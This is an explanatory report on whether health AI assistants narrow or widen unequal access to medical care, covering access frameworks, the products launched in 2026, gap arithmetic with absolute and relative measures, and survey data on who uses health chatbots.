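# Do health AI assistants reduce discrimination in access to care, and how do expectations of fairness affect trust?

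## Unequal access to care and what health AI assistants do

A health AI assistant is software that a patient talks to about symptoms, treatment, costs or where to get care. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to reply to what people type or say. During 2026 several of the largest technology companies launched health assistants, and public health services began adding them to their own apps. Researchers and companies disagree about whether these assistants will narrow or widen inequalities in medical care. The effect depends partly on what the assistants do and partly on what people expect of them, since someone who expects unfair treatment may never ask for help.

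### Access as a chain

Access to care is a person's ability to find, reach, afford and receive suitable care when they need it. Older definitions were looser. Penchansky and Thomas, for example, called it "the degree of fit between clients and the system" (quoted in *Accessing primary care and the importance of 'human fit'*). In *Patient-centred access to health care*, Levesque, Harris and Russell (2013) reviewed the earlier definitions and reorganised them into a sequence of steps, each of which depends on both the service and the person. Researchers still use this framework. *Barriers and enablers to primary health care center access for older people*, for example, applies it to Lebanon.

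Getting care takes five steps. First, a person has to recognise that something is wrong and know that a service exists which could help. Second, they have to look for that service, which people do only if they find it acceptable to ask. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a society that forbids casual touch between unmarried men and women. If most clinicians there are men, women will find it harder to seek care, however many clinics are open. Third, the person has to reach the service, which is impossible for a casual worker who cannot leave a shift or an older person who cannot travel. Fourth, they have to pay, and the cost includes lost wages as well as the fee. Finally, they receive care that suits their need and take part in the decisions about it.

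Some scholars would leave that last link out and count a person as having access once a service is within reach and affordable. Levesque and colleagues disagree, arguing that a poor person's chance to see an untrained healer is not the same access as a richer person's chance to see a specialist if the two lead to different results. A free chatbot therefore gives access to everyone with a phone if quality does not count, but only to the people it advises well if quality does.

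Two recent US figures illustrate failures at the later links, reaching and paying. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026) reports that more than 150 rural hospitals have closed or stopped inpatient care since 2010, and that over 400 more could close because of their finances. Enhanced federal subsidies for insurance premiums expired at the end of 2025, and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected that 4.8 million more people would go without insurance in 2026 unless Congress extended them. These figures count lost services and lost insurance, and the insurance figure is a forecast. They don't measure an access gap in the strict sense, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people with a need who get care for it.

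### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference in care or health between groups, and discrimination is one possible cause. If people in a district whose hospital has closed get less care than people in the nearest city, that is a disparity, but it does not by itself show that anyone discriminated against them.

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a trait such as race, sex or disability. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, gives an example from kidney medicine. Clinicians used to estimate kidney function with one calculation for Black patients and another for everyone else. The same blood result gave a Black patient a higher estimate, which made the patient look healthier on paper, and many Black patients did not receive a transplant as a result. This counts as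 direct discrimination even if nobody meant harm, because the calculation used race itself and left Black patients worse off.

Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. KFF describes an appointment-scheduling program that took account of employment, postcode, type of insurance and past missed appointments. The program did not need to use race to disadvantage Black patients, who waited 33% longer than others, because all of these items correlate with race in the United States. Data that stands in for something it does not state, as a postcode can for race, is called a proxy. A clinic has a legitimate reason to avoid empty slots, so a dispute about such a program would depend on whether that reason justifies the longer wait.

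An assistant can reduce a disparity without reducing discrimination. A rural patient might get useful advice at midnight and still have to use the same discriminatory scheduling program in the morning. An assistant that answers every user equally well might also widen a disparity if the people who use it were already getting the most care.

### What the assistants can do in late 2026

The most widely used health AI assistants are general chatbots. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, and in July it put the figure at more than 300 million. A user can describe a symptom, paste in a letter from a hospital or ask what an insurance term means, without connecting any records.

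Dedicated health products also use the user's own information. *The health AI agent rush*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists five launches between 7 January and 19 March 2026, the last of them Perplexity Health. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares four of these five products and the slightly older Verily Me. The terms have changed since that comparison, and the table below gives OpenAI's later terms.

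| Product | Launch | What it does beyond answering questions | Terms for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily Me | Late 2025 | Licensed clinicians review the user's records and send recommendations | Free |
| ChatGPT Health | 7 January 2026 | Draws on connected medical records and Apple Health data | Free; paying users get a stronger model |
| Claude for Healthcare | 11 January 2026 | Summarises records and looks for patterns in data from wearable devices | Part of paid plans |
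| Amazon Health AI | 22 January 2026 | Books appointments, requests prescription renewals, connects the user to a clinician | No membership needed; a visit by message costs $29 outside an offer for Prime members |
| Copilot Health | 12 March 2026 | Searches for clinicians by location, insurance and language | Waiting list in April 2026, with a subscription planned |

ChatGPT Health began with a small group of testers and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the product supports clinicians' care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In July, OpenAI began opening it to all American adults, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon's product goes furthest in acting for the patient. Amazon says a conversation can end with a message to a clinician at One Medical, its own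 chain of clinics, and a prescription at a pharmacy the patient chooses. In November 2026, Apple launched a chatbot that it presents as a research study, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

Health services also run their own assistants. A referral chatbot asks about a patient's problem and directs them to a suitable service, which usually involves triage, or deciding how urgently they need care. England's National Health Service (NHS) is building one into the NHS App. Stan (2026) reported in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the tool would send people to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department and would reach 200,000 people in its first year, and that health leaders questioned the evidence behind it. The NHS plans a full rollout by April 2028, according to GMJ News' *NHS to Deploy AI for Patient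 Triage in Digital App* (2026). In New Brunswick, Canada, two health networks gave some patients a more limited tool that uses approved guidance to answer questions outside clinic hours; in one network, these patients are in the cardiac, surgical and maternity programmes, according to EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps* (2026).

Patients can use telephone agents without an app. Amazon Connect Health, which Amazon sells to clinics and hospitals, answers calls, confirms the caller's identity, checks their insurance and books the appointment during the call. Pennic (2026) reported in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that by November 2026 it could also handle prescription refills and locked passwords in the same conversation. Amazon credits the system with a 30% fall in abandoned calls at UC San Diego Health.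 The figure is Amazon's own, and because it is an average over all callers, it does not show whether the people who had the most trouble getting through, such as those with little English, benefited as much as the rest.

Health AI assistants differ from the software that hospitals and insurers use on patients, who may never see it. Patients can reject an assistant's advice or rephrase their question, which they can't do with a program that runs out of their sight. Hospitals use such programs to predict which patients are at risk and to plan appointments. KFF notes that 84% of health insurers in a 2025 survey across 16 American states reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes that included prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides in advance whether to approve a treatment. This category also includes biased allocation programs and tools for staff, such as those in OpenAI's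 *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Some products fit both categories, such as Amazon Connect Health, which talks to patients by telephone and also drafts clinical notes and billing codes.

### The case for help and the case for harm

The hopeful argument is that an assistant makes each step of getting care easier. People who don't know whether a symptom matters can ask, often without paying a fee or waiting for an appointment. A language model can reply in many languages, while a clinic may have interpreters for two or three, or none. Users also don't have to face another person. Levesque and colleagues point out that abuse and neglect discourage people from ethnic minorities from seeking care. Someone with that experience, or with an embarrassing complaint, may ask a machine a question they would keep from a doctor.

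There is clearly some demand for health AI assistants. Barnhart cites OpenAI's figures that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours and that rural American communities send about 600,000 health messages a week. These figures do not show that the people asking had no doctor or that the answers helped them. Athni lists wider reach, shorter waits, fewer hospital visits and lower costs as potential gains, but the evidence for some of these is weak. The study Athni cites for fewer emergency visits followed patients with gynaecological cancers through chemotherapy, and they already had a clinical team.

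The pessimistic argument involves three separate mechanisms, and a critic could accept one and doubt the others. One is biased training text. Medical writing contains old errors about race, and a model that learns from it can repeat them. KFF describes a test in which every chatbot wrongly stated that Black people's normal lung function tends to be lower than White people's, an idea built into an older formula for lung capacity. Gaps in the data cause similar harm. Marko, Neagu and Anand (2025), in *Examining inclusivity*, reviewed 129 articles on AI in health and social care and found that poor representation in training data was associated with worse results for marginalised groups. They searched the literature in June 2023, before any of the dedicated products existed, so their review shows that the mechanism is real in medical AI but provides little evidence of how strongly it affects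 current assistants.

Uptake is also unequal, because even a free assistant requires a device, a connection and some confidence in using both. Apple's study app is an extreme case, since participants need an iPhone 15 or newer, according to Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026). Free users can use ChatGPT's health feature, but OpenAI reserves its strongest health model for paying users. If better-off people adopt assistants sooner and get better versions, the gap between them and everyone else can grow even while everyone benefits.

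The remaining mechanism is substitution, which Barnhart discusses at the greatest length. Suppose a patient who cannot afford her medicine asks what happens if she misses a daily dose. The assistant correctly answers that one missed dose carries little immediate risk. Reassured, she begins to stretch her supply, which can be fatal for a condition such as diabetes. The information is accurate, but she is harmed because she has nobody else to ask and no cheaper way to get the drug. On a larger scale, Barnhart expects tiered access, in which some patients see a clinician who uses AI and others get only the chatbot, and expects politicians to delay spending on clinics because the need appears to have been met. Well-insured users can also get bad advice, but they are more likely to have a doctor who will catch the mistake.

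Barnhart labels these as anticipated risks, meaning they follow plausibly from known facts but nobody has fully demonstrated them yet. The supporting evidence is indirect. In one American survey, 246 of 564 people said they had taken antibiotics without a prescription, and the reasons they gave included lack of transport, lack of insurance and the price of a visit. These people were already treating themselves. A chatbot might give them another way to do so or dissuade some of them, but we cannot tell which from the survey.

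Much of the disagreement depends on what a person would have done without the assistant. A chatbot's answer may be a poor substitute for a doctor's visit, but it may be the only care available to someone who would otherwise have done nothing. Since there are users of both kinds, each argument can be right about some of them.

### Expected fairness, actual fairness and trust

Expected fairness is a person's belief, formed before or independently of using a tool, that it will treat people like them as well as it treats others. Actual fairness is whether the tool does so. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something that could harm them. The three are easily confused, but they do not always occur together. A woman may believe that a machine cannot be prejudiced, rely on it, and get worse advice than a man with the same symptoms. Another may expect prejudice, avoid the tool, and miss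 advice that would have helped her. A third may think the tool is fair but refuse to rely on it because she thinks it gets things wrong for everyone.

The number of people who use health chatbots doesn't measure how many trust them. According to KFF, about a third of American adults ask chatbots about health, while two-thirds of adults have little or no trust in the answers. The aim is warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how well the tool performs for the person relying on it. A campaign to raise confidence in an assistant is therefore justified only to the extent that the assistant performs well, and some people may be right to distrust it.

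These beliefs are part of access. Levesque and colleagues note that access, broadly defined, includes the delay between wanting care and looking for it, and that trust in the health system and expectations of it affect this delay. A patient who expects to be dismissed may give up before looking for care, and so before price or distance matters.

It also matters whether patients trust the tool, a clinician, or the institution behind either. Someone whom a hospital has turned away may prefer a chatbot because it is not the hospital, and that reason disappears once the hospital puts the same model into its own app. A patient who has relied on the NHS all her life may instead trust the model more if the NHS offers it. Companies know that trust can carry over from one product to another. Amazon's announcement of its health assistant lists "the trust customers already have with Amazon" among its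 advantages. Customers formed that trust largely by buying things there, so it is no evidence about the quality of the assistant's medical advice.

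## Choosing the comparison and measuring whether a gap has narrowed

An evaluator can reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant by comparing it with different alternatives. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with the same urgent symptom, 40 would get suitable care with no help, 55 after a web search, 60 with the assistant, 65 through their clinic's existing referral form and 85 after speaking to a clinician. The assistant does better than no help or a web search, but worse than the form or a clinician.

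### What the assistant replaces

The right comparator is whatever would have happened without the assistant. "No care" fits someone who would have waited, but using it for someone who would have typed the symptom into a search engine attributes to the assistant help the person already had. A clinic that plans to replace its referral form with a chatbot should compare the two, as an English study of referrals did. If a health authority is considering leaving a post unfilled because patients can ask an assistant, it should compare the assistant with a clinician.

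An assistant's effect on a gap also depends on what each group would otherwise have done, even if its advice is the same. Suppose well-off users would have seen a clinician and poorer users would have had no help. If everyone switches to the assistant, the gap shrinks from 45 points to zero, but more than half of that change comes from making well-off people worse off. Now suppose both groups had a clinician, and only the poorer group's clinic closes, leaving them with the assistant. A 25-point gap opens.

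One argument for releasing an imperfect assistant is that it is better than nothing. *Web-Based Interventions for Behavior Change and Self-Management* describes a precedent in which rural Australians who had trouble reaching a therapist trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, could get the treatment online instead. For those patients, a comparison with weekly sessions in a city would have been irrelevant. But the argument holds only if the person has no alternative and the assistant does more good than harm when nobody is there to correct it. False reassurance can be worse than no advice if the person would otherwise have been worried enough to go to a hospital.

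The objection is that this accepts a lower standard for the poor. *The Inverse Care Law* (Tudor Hart, 1971) made the same objection to a proposal by Seale, a critic of the NHS, who wanted a paid service alongside a basic one that left out what he called frills: time, convenience, freedom of choice and privacy. Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, answered that nobody had shown which parts of medicine are frills, since a patient's life can depend on a doctor's readiness to listen. He called the basic tier "veterinary care" and the bottom half of a "traditional double standard".

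His essay also describes a stopgap that lasted. Before the NHS, workers in coalmining areas paid a few pence a week into clubs that gave them free treatment from a club doctor. James, whom Tudor Hart quotes, thought the clubs humane. But they encouraged doctors to take on more patients than they could treat well, and they separated club patients from those who could pay. James thought the NHS preserved the worst features of general practice. *Viewing Mobile Health Technology Design Through the Lens of Amplification Theory* gives a more general reason for doubt, based on Kentaro Toyama's argument that technology multiplies the capacities people and institutions already have, so it cannot substitute for missing ones.

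Whether to compare an assistant with no care at all depends on the decision being made. A patient who has no doctor tonight may well be better off with the assistant, and withholding it would not produce a doctor. But when a government could pay for a clinic, the lack of care is partly its own choice.

### Use, advice, care or health

An evaluator must also decide what to count, and use is the easiest thing to count but the hardest to interpret. Poor people in Britain consulted doctors more often than others, and Rein concluded that the NHS had no significant class differences in access to care. Tudor Hart disagreed and thought that poor people consulted more because they were sicker. He also cited a survey in which middle-class patients under 45 consulted 53% less than working-class patients, while those over 75 consulted 62% more. He thought this was because administration took up more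 of the working-class visits before retirement age. Heavy use of an assistant by a poor group could likewise mean greater need, greater benefit or a lack of anywhere else to go.

Correct advice tells an evaluator more, but several steps separate it from care. Tugwell, de Savigny and colleagues (2006), in *Applying clinical epidemiological methods to health equity*, multiply the steps together. One of their two examples is joint replacement for arthritis, which they assume works equally well for rich and poor patients, with an efficacy of 86%. They then multiply by four further shares:

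| Step | Richest | Poorest |
|---|---|---|
| Has a doctor treating the arthritis | 83% | 76% |
| Doctor recognises the need for surgery | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon recommends it | 98% | 98% |
| Patient is willing | 36% | 28% |
| **Benefit that remains of the original 86%** | **12.6%** | **7.7%** |

No step differs by more than eight points, but the differences multiply, so the richest patients get 1.6 times the benefit. Tugwell and colleagues guessed some of their inputs and offer the result as an illustration. The same multiplication applies to an assistant, which could advise everyone perfectly and still leave a large difference in who gets treated.

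Health is the outcome that ultimately matters, but it changes slowly and for many reasons, and two measures of it can disagree. *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?* examined Matlab in Bangladesh. In one programme area, inequality between rich and poor grew for deaths of newborns and fell for deaths of older children. Inequality in newborn deaths probably grew because the programme had moved maternity care from the community into facilities, which richer families used more. Care received by people who need it comes between advice and health, and is the outcome closest to access.

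### The arithmetic of a gap

Call the better-served group A and the other group B. Let u be the share of a group that uses the assistant, counting only people with a need for care. Let e be the average rise in a user's chance of getting that care, measured against the chosen comparator. If the assistant has no effect on people who don't use it, then:

change in gap = uA × eA − uB × eB

Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B receive care, a gap of 20 points, and 48% of A and 28% of B use the assistant. The usage shares match figures by income from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the other numbers are hypothetical. If the assistant raises each user's chance of receiving care by 10 points, A's rate rises by 0.48 × 10 = 4.8 points to 64.8%, and B's rises by 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 points to 42.8%. Both groups are better off, but the gap grows to 22 points. If B's users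 gain 20 points while A's still gain 10, B's rate reaches 45.6% and the gap falls to 19.2 points.

The gap stays the same when the two products are equal, which requires B's users to gain 48 ÷ 28, or 1.71, times as much as A's. If the assistant helps users in both groups equally, the gap widens.

A developer can narrow the gap by getting more of group B to use the tool or by helping each user in that group more. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* summarises a model by Veinot and colleagues in which inequality can arise in access to the tool, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. Access and uptake determine u, while adherence and effectiveness determine e.

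Under the formula, harm to group A counts as progress. If the assistant talked A's users out of getting care, so that each lost 10 points, and did nothing for B, the gap would fall to 15.2 points though nobody would be better off. An evaluator should therefore report each group's rate along with the gap. The formula also omits any effect on people who never use the assistant, who would lose too if it caused a clinic to close.

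### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is the difference in percentage points. The relative gap is a ratio, here 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. An evaluator can also compare the shares who go without care, which again gives a ratio of 1.5 at the start. The three measures soon give different results on whether the gap has narrowed. In the table, A's users always gain 10 points.

| Gain for each user in B | Care in A | Care in B | Absolute gap | Ratio of care, A to B | Ratio of people without care, B to A |
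|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 points | 64.8% | 42.8% | 22 points | 1.51 | 1.63 |
| 15 points | 64.8% | 44.2% | 20.6 points | 1.47 | 1.59 |
| 20 points | 64.8% | 45.6% | 19.2 points | 1.42 | 1.55 |

With a gain of 15 points, the absolute gap grows while the ratio of care falls. With a gain of 20, both measures improve, but the ratio of group B's share without care to group A's is still higher than before.

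Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when the absolute gap and the ratio move in opposite directions. When both groups' rates are rising, the ratio grows only if the absolute gap grows by more than the original gap multiplied by the proportional rise in the lower rate. In the 15-point case, B's rate rises by 10.5%, so the absolute gap would have to grow by more than 2.1 points. It grows by only 0.6 points, so the ratio falls.

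Such conflicts are common in real data. Moonesinghe and Beckles report that between 1950 and 1988 the difference between Black and White infant death rates in the United States fell from 17.1 to 9.1 per 1,000 births, while the Black rate rose from 64% to 107% above the White rate. The reverse happened with births in Ethiopian health facilities. According to *Levels, Trends, and Inequalities in Using Institutional Delivery Services*, the share of births in facilities rose from 0.8% to 13.9% among the poorest families and from 22.9% to 77.5% among the richest. The absolute gap nearly tripled, from 22 to 64 percentage points, while the ratio fell from about 29 to under 6.

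The choice of measure also affects whether readers think a gap has narrowed. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students death rates for two populations before and after an invented health programme. In one set of cases, the absolute gap shrank while the ratio grew. Students judged that inequality had increased in 35% of answers before a graph of the ratio was added, and in 70% after. A graph of the difference produced no such rise. The sample is small, but every student could see the underlying rates throughout, so the change in their answers came from the graph.

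Moonesinghe and Beckles note that the absolute gap, together with the size of the groups, gives the number of people affected, while a ratio allows comparison between outcomes on different scales. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* cites a pragmatic argument by Mackenbach and colleagues that a smaller absolute gap should count as success, because relative gaps are harder to shrink when health is improving. For access to care, the absolute gap seems the better main measure, since one percentage point is one in every hundred people who need care. But an evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one that makes the product look good. Naming the main measure in advance and publishing both the absolute gap and the ratio, with the rates behind them, guards against this.

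### Why helpful programmes can widen gaps

Tudor Hart's inverse care law states that the places that most need good medical care tend to have the least. His evidence came largely from industrial Britain, and he admitted that much of it was not statistical. Family doctors in the sickest areas had more patients, less hospital support and older premises. In mainly working-class areas, 80% of surgeries dated from before 1900, compared with fewer than half in middle-class areas. Doctors who could choose where to work tended to go to better-off places, and well-equipped hospitals attracted still more staff and equipment. Tudor Hart blamed the market, and argued that the law applies more fully where care is more exposed to market forces. Free assistants reduce that exposure, but don't remove it if the strongest models go to people who pay.

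The law covers only where good care is provided. White, Adams and Heywood (2009) point out in *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities* that people may also differ in how they respond to a service once they have it. They argue that inequality can arise at every stage of planning and delivery, and that one cause is relying on people to change their own behaviour.

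Whether a gap appears to have narrowed also depends on when it is measured. From studies of child health in Brazil, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000), in *Explaining trends in inequities*, proposed that new programmes reach richer people first, and that poorer people begin to catch up only when the rich have little left to gain. They called this the inverse equity hypothesis. *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) tested it using data on births in health facilities from 286 surveys in 89 low- and middle-income countries. Absolute gaps were widest when about half of all births took place in a facility. Below that level the richest fifth was pulling ahead, and from about 60% upwards the poorest fifth was lagging behind everyone else.

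An early study of a health assistant may therefore find a growing gap that later closes. But the gap may not close, because companies keep releasing better assistants and richer users may switch to them. Giving birth in a health facility, by contrast, stays much the same service while poorer families catch up.

When a programme creates or widens a gap, researchers call the result an intervention-generated inequality. In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues gathered 12 systematic reviews of public health measures in rich countries. Media campaigns and workplace smoking bans tended to widen gaps between social classes, while free resources and higher tobacco prices tended to narrow them. Efforts to promote folic acid, which women take to prevent birth defects, had similarly mixed results. A national campaign increased inequality in who took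 it, adding a targeted component removed the difference in effect between groups, and free supplements reduced inequality.

An assistant that only gives information resembles the campaign, and one that also books a free appointment is closer to the free supplement. The analogy is loose because Lorenc and colleagues left out measures that help people reach medical care. They also call their conclusion tentative and warn that an unequal effect does not prove a wider gap. An evaluator needs to know each group's starting point as well. Several ethnic minorities in Britain, for example, smoke less than the White population, so a programme that helped White smokers most would not widen a gap at the minorities' expense.

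Public health policies can narrow gaps as well as widen them. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, an overview of 29 reviews, found that food subsidies and immunisation had reduced inequalities, while other policies had no effect or appeared to increase them. *Has India's national rural health mission reduced inequities in maternal health services?* found that, in one group of Indian states, an index of relative inequality in births in health facilities fell from 11.7 in 2000–04 to 1.3 in 2011–12, after the government began a national rural health programme. The study compared periods before and after the programme began, so other changes may have contributed. Relative inequality also tends to fall as a service approaches full coverage.

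### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Equal treatment means that two people with the same case get the same response, whoever they are. Equal outcomes mean that the same share of each group gets care. These conflict in the worked example, because giving every user identical help widens the gap. *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* supports Ceci and Papierno's argument that people who are already advantaged always gain more from programmes open to everyone. The tendency is real, but "always" is too strong given the Indian figures. To keep the gap from widening, an assistant would have to do more for group B, perhaps by telephoning the clinic for a user who cannot book online. It could offer that help to anyone in either group who reports the difficulty, so that the service depends on need rather than race or income.

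Measures of equal treatment can conflict. Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 older users, of whom 200 need urgent care, and 1,000 younger users, of whom 50 do. In both groups, it identifies 80% of urgent cases and wrongly sends 10% of the other users to hospital. In total, it sends 240 older users to hospital, of whom 160 need urgent care, and 135 younger users, of whom 40 do. Its error rates are equal, but its instruction to go to hospital is correct 67% of the time for older users and 30% of the time for younger ones. Making the instruction equally reliable for both groups would make the error rates unequal. A developer has to choose which measure to equalize based on whether a missed emergency or a wasted journey does more harm.

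Asking people which rule is fair does not establish which one to use, because their answers can change with the information they are given. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, to rate invented systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. When separate models for each group were equally accurate, or their accuracy was unknown, participants preferred a system that served both groups equally well. When one group's model was more accurate, they tended to prefer a system that kept the difference, even over one that raised accuracy for the worse-served group to the higher level without reducing it for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants had anchored on the accuracy figures they saw first. Participants' judgments also depended on whether a difference seemed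 to come from the difficulty of the task or from a shortage of data.

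## Finding out who uses the assistants, why, and who is left out

To judge whether an assistant narrows a gap in care, an evaluator needs to know what share of each group uses it. Companies publish totals, such as OpenAI's figure of 300 million people a week, which do not separate rich users from poor ones. Surveys can separate them, and several organisations ran large surveys between October 2025 and July 2026. These surveys all rely on people's own accounts of what they did.

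### The main surveys

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey about eight health reasons for using a chatbot, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor. In a poll that ended in March, KFF (2026) asked about physical and mental health separately. In May, it asked a larger sample about monthly use (KFF, 2026). *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of American non-profit organisations. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) describes a smaller survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

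| Survey | Dates | US adults | Who counted as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC (Burke-Garcia) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 | Has used AI at least once to get health information | 27% |
| Gallup (West Health) | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, March | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
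| KFF, May | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Each question counts something different, so the last column does not show a trend. According to PBS, Pew found in October 2025 that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Real growth probably explains part of the difference between that figure and June's 34%, but a list of eight specific reasons may also remind people of uses that a general question would miss. Repeating the same question measures growth better. KFF did so and found that monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. NORC also repeated its survey, and its *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among people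 aged 45 and older and among first-time users.

The name given to the technology seems to matter less. In June 2025, the polling firm Verasight randomly split about 1,000 American adults into two halves and asked whether they had used the technology for health in the past year, giving it a different name in each half. *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% of those asked about an "artificial intelligence tool" said yes. *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% of those asked about a "large language model" said yes, a difference within the margin of error. Both figures are nearly twice what NORC and Gallup found a few months later, which suggests that the choice of sample and the answer options can matter more than a change in wording.

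People may also use AI for health without realizing it. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that, among Gallup respondents who had recently used AI for health, 61% had used a general chatbot and 55% had used AI built into web searches. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the results, so some people who told pollsters they don't use AI for health have probably read its answers.

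### Differences by income, education, age and race

Pew's survey gives the fullest breakdown of who uses chatbots for health:

| Characteristic | Share of adults who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Family income | Upper 48%, middle 33%, lower 28% |
| Education | Four-year degree 44%, some college 34%, high school or less 23% |
| Age | 18–29: 44%, 30–49: 40%, 50–64: 32%, 65 and older: 17% |
| Race and ethnicity | Asian 56%, Hispanic 39%, Black 35%, White 29% |

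The first three rows follow the usual digital divide, in which richer, younger and better-educated people have more access to technology and more skill with it. Race does not follow this pattern, since White adults had the lowest rate. The figure for Asian adults covers only those who speak English, so it leaves out people who would have the most trouble talking to an English-speaking doctor.

The income gap may be smaller for regular use. The summary of KFF's May poll describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes, but in the detailed results, about three in ten people in every income and education group use it monthly. Perhaps richer people are more likely to have tried a chatbot, but poorer users return to it more often. KFF and Pew also divide incomes differently. A 20-point gap in ever using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of a 20-point gap in using one when ill.

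In KFF's March poll, use of AI for physical health did not differ by race or insurance, but use for mental health did. Overall, 16% of adults had asked AI about their mental health in the past year, including 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults. By race and ethnicity, the share was 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among White adults. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 40% of the uninsured used AI for either purpose, compared with 32% nationally. Mental health probably accounts for much of that difference.

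These figures do not show that lacking insurance leads people to ask a chatbot about depression, because age could also explain the pattern. Among adults under 30, 28% used AI for mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and older, and young adults are more likely to be uninsured. Comparing insured and uninsured people of the same age would help separate the two explanations.

Data from other countries are harder to compare. In Britain, Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults online between 24 and 30 March 2026 for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). 25% said they had used a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a family doctor or another NHS service, and 15% said they had used one instead; respondents could choose both answers. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,100 British adults where they go first for health information, and 8% named an AI tool such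 as ChatGPT, about the same share as named friends or family.

An older Australian survey found that some disadvantaged groups were more likely to use ChatGPT for health questions. Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery (2025), in *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024*, surveyed 2,034 adults in June 2024, when only 9.9% had asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months. People who spoke a language other than English at home made up 24.2% of the sample but 38.0% of these users, so about 16% of them had asked a health question, compared with 8% of people in English-speaking homes. People with limited health literacy (difficulty understanding and using medical information) were also more likely to be users. Use barely varied with the level of disadvantage in a person's postcode, although a postcode can contain both rich and poor households.

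The Australian result supports the hope that assistants reach people whom clinics serve badly, but it comes from a study of 187 users of a much earlier version of ChatGPT. Ayre and colleagues also found that users from non-English-speaking homes were more likely to ask questions that would normally need a clinician, such as what to do about a specific problem, so the quality of the advice would affect them more.

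### Why richer people use chatbots more but poorer users more often cite cost

Pew found that lower-income adults used chatbots least, which seems to conflict with the reasons people give for using them. In KFF's March poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said that being unable to afford a doctor was a major reason for turning to AI, compared with 19% of all users. Gallup found that 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with $180,000 or more. Medical Economics (2026) covered similar figures under the subheading "Younger, uninsured and lower-income patients lead the shift", which Pew's finding on income does not support.

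Both findings can be true because Pew's percentages are shares of all adults, while the figures about cost are shares of users. The table below applies Gallup's percentages to Pew's, but only as an illustration, since the two surveys used different income bands and periods.

| | Lower income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100 | 100 |
| Use chatbots for health | 28 | 48 |
| Use them because they could not pay for a doctor | 9 | 1 |
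| Use them only for other reasons | 19 | 47 |

Poorer people are less likely to use a chatbot for health, but those who do are much more likely than richer users to have been unable to afford a visit. Under the gap formula, this difference in use would widen a gap in care if every user benefited equally. However, the nine people who could not pay might benefit more than the other users from a good answer and be harmed more by a bad one.

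The same answer can also produce very different percentages, depending on which group is counted. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. That is 43% of people who use chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026) and about 65% of people who use them for health. A writer can therefore make cost look more or less important by choosing which percentage to report.

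Question wording also matters, because someone who likes getting free information may have no trouble paying for a doctor. Gallup distinguished between recent users who did not want to pay for a visit (27%) and those who were unable to (14%). In the same survey, 21% said they had no time to make an appointment and 16% said they could not access a doctor. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and older.

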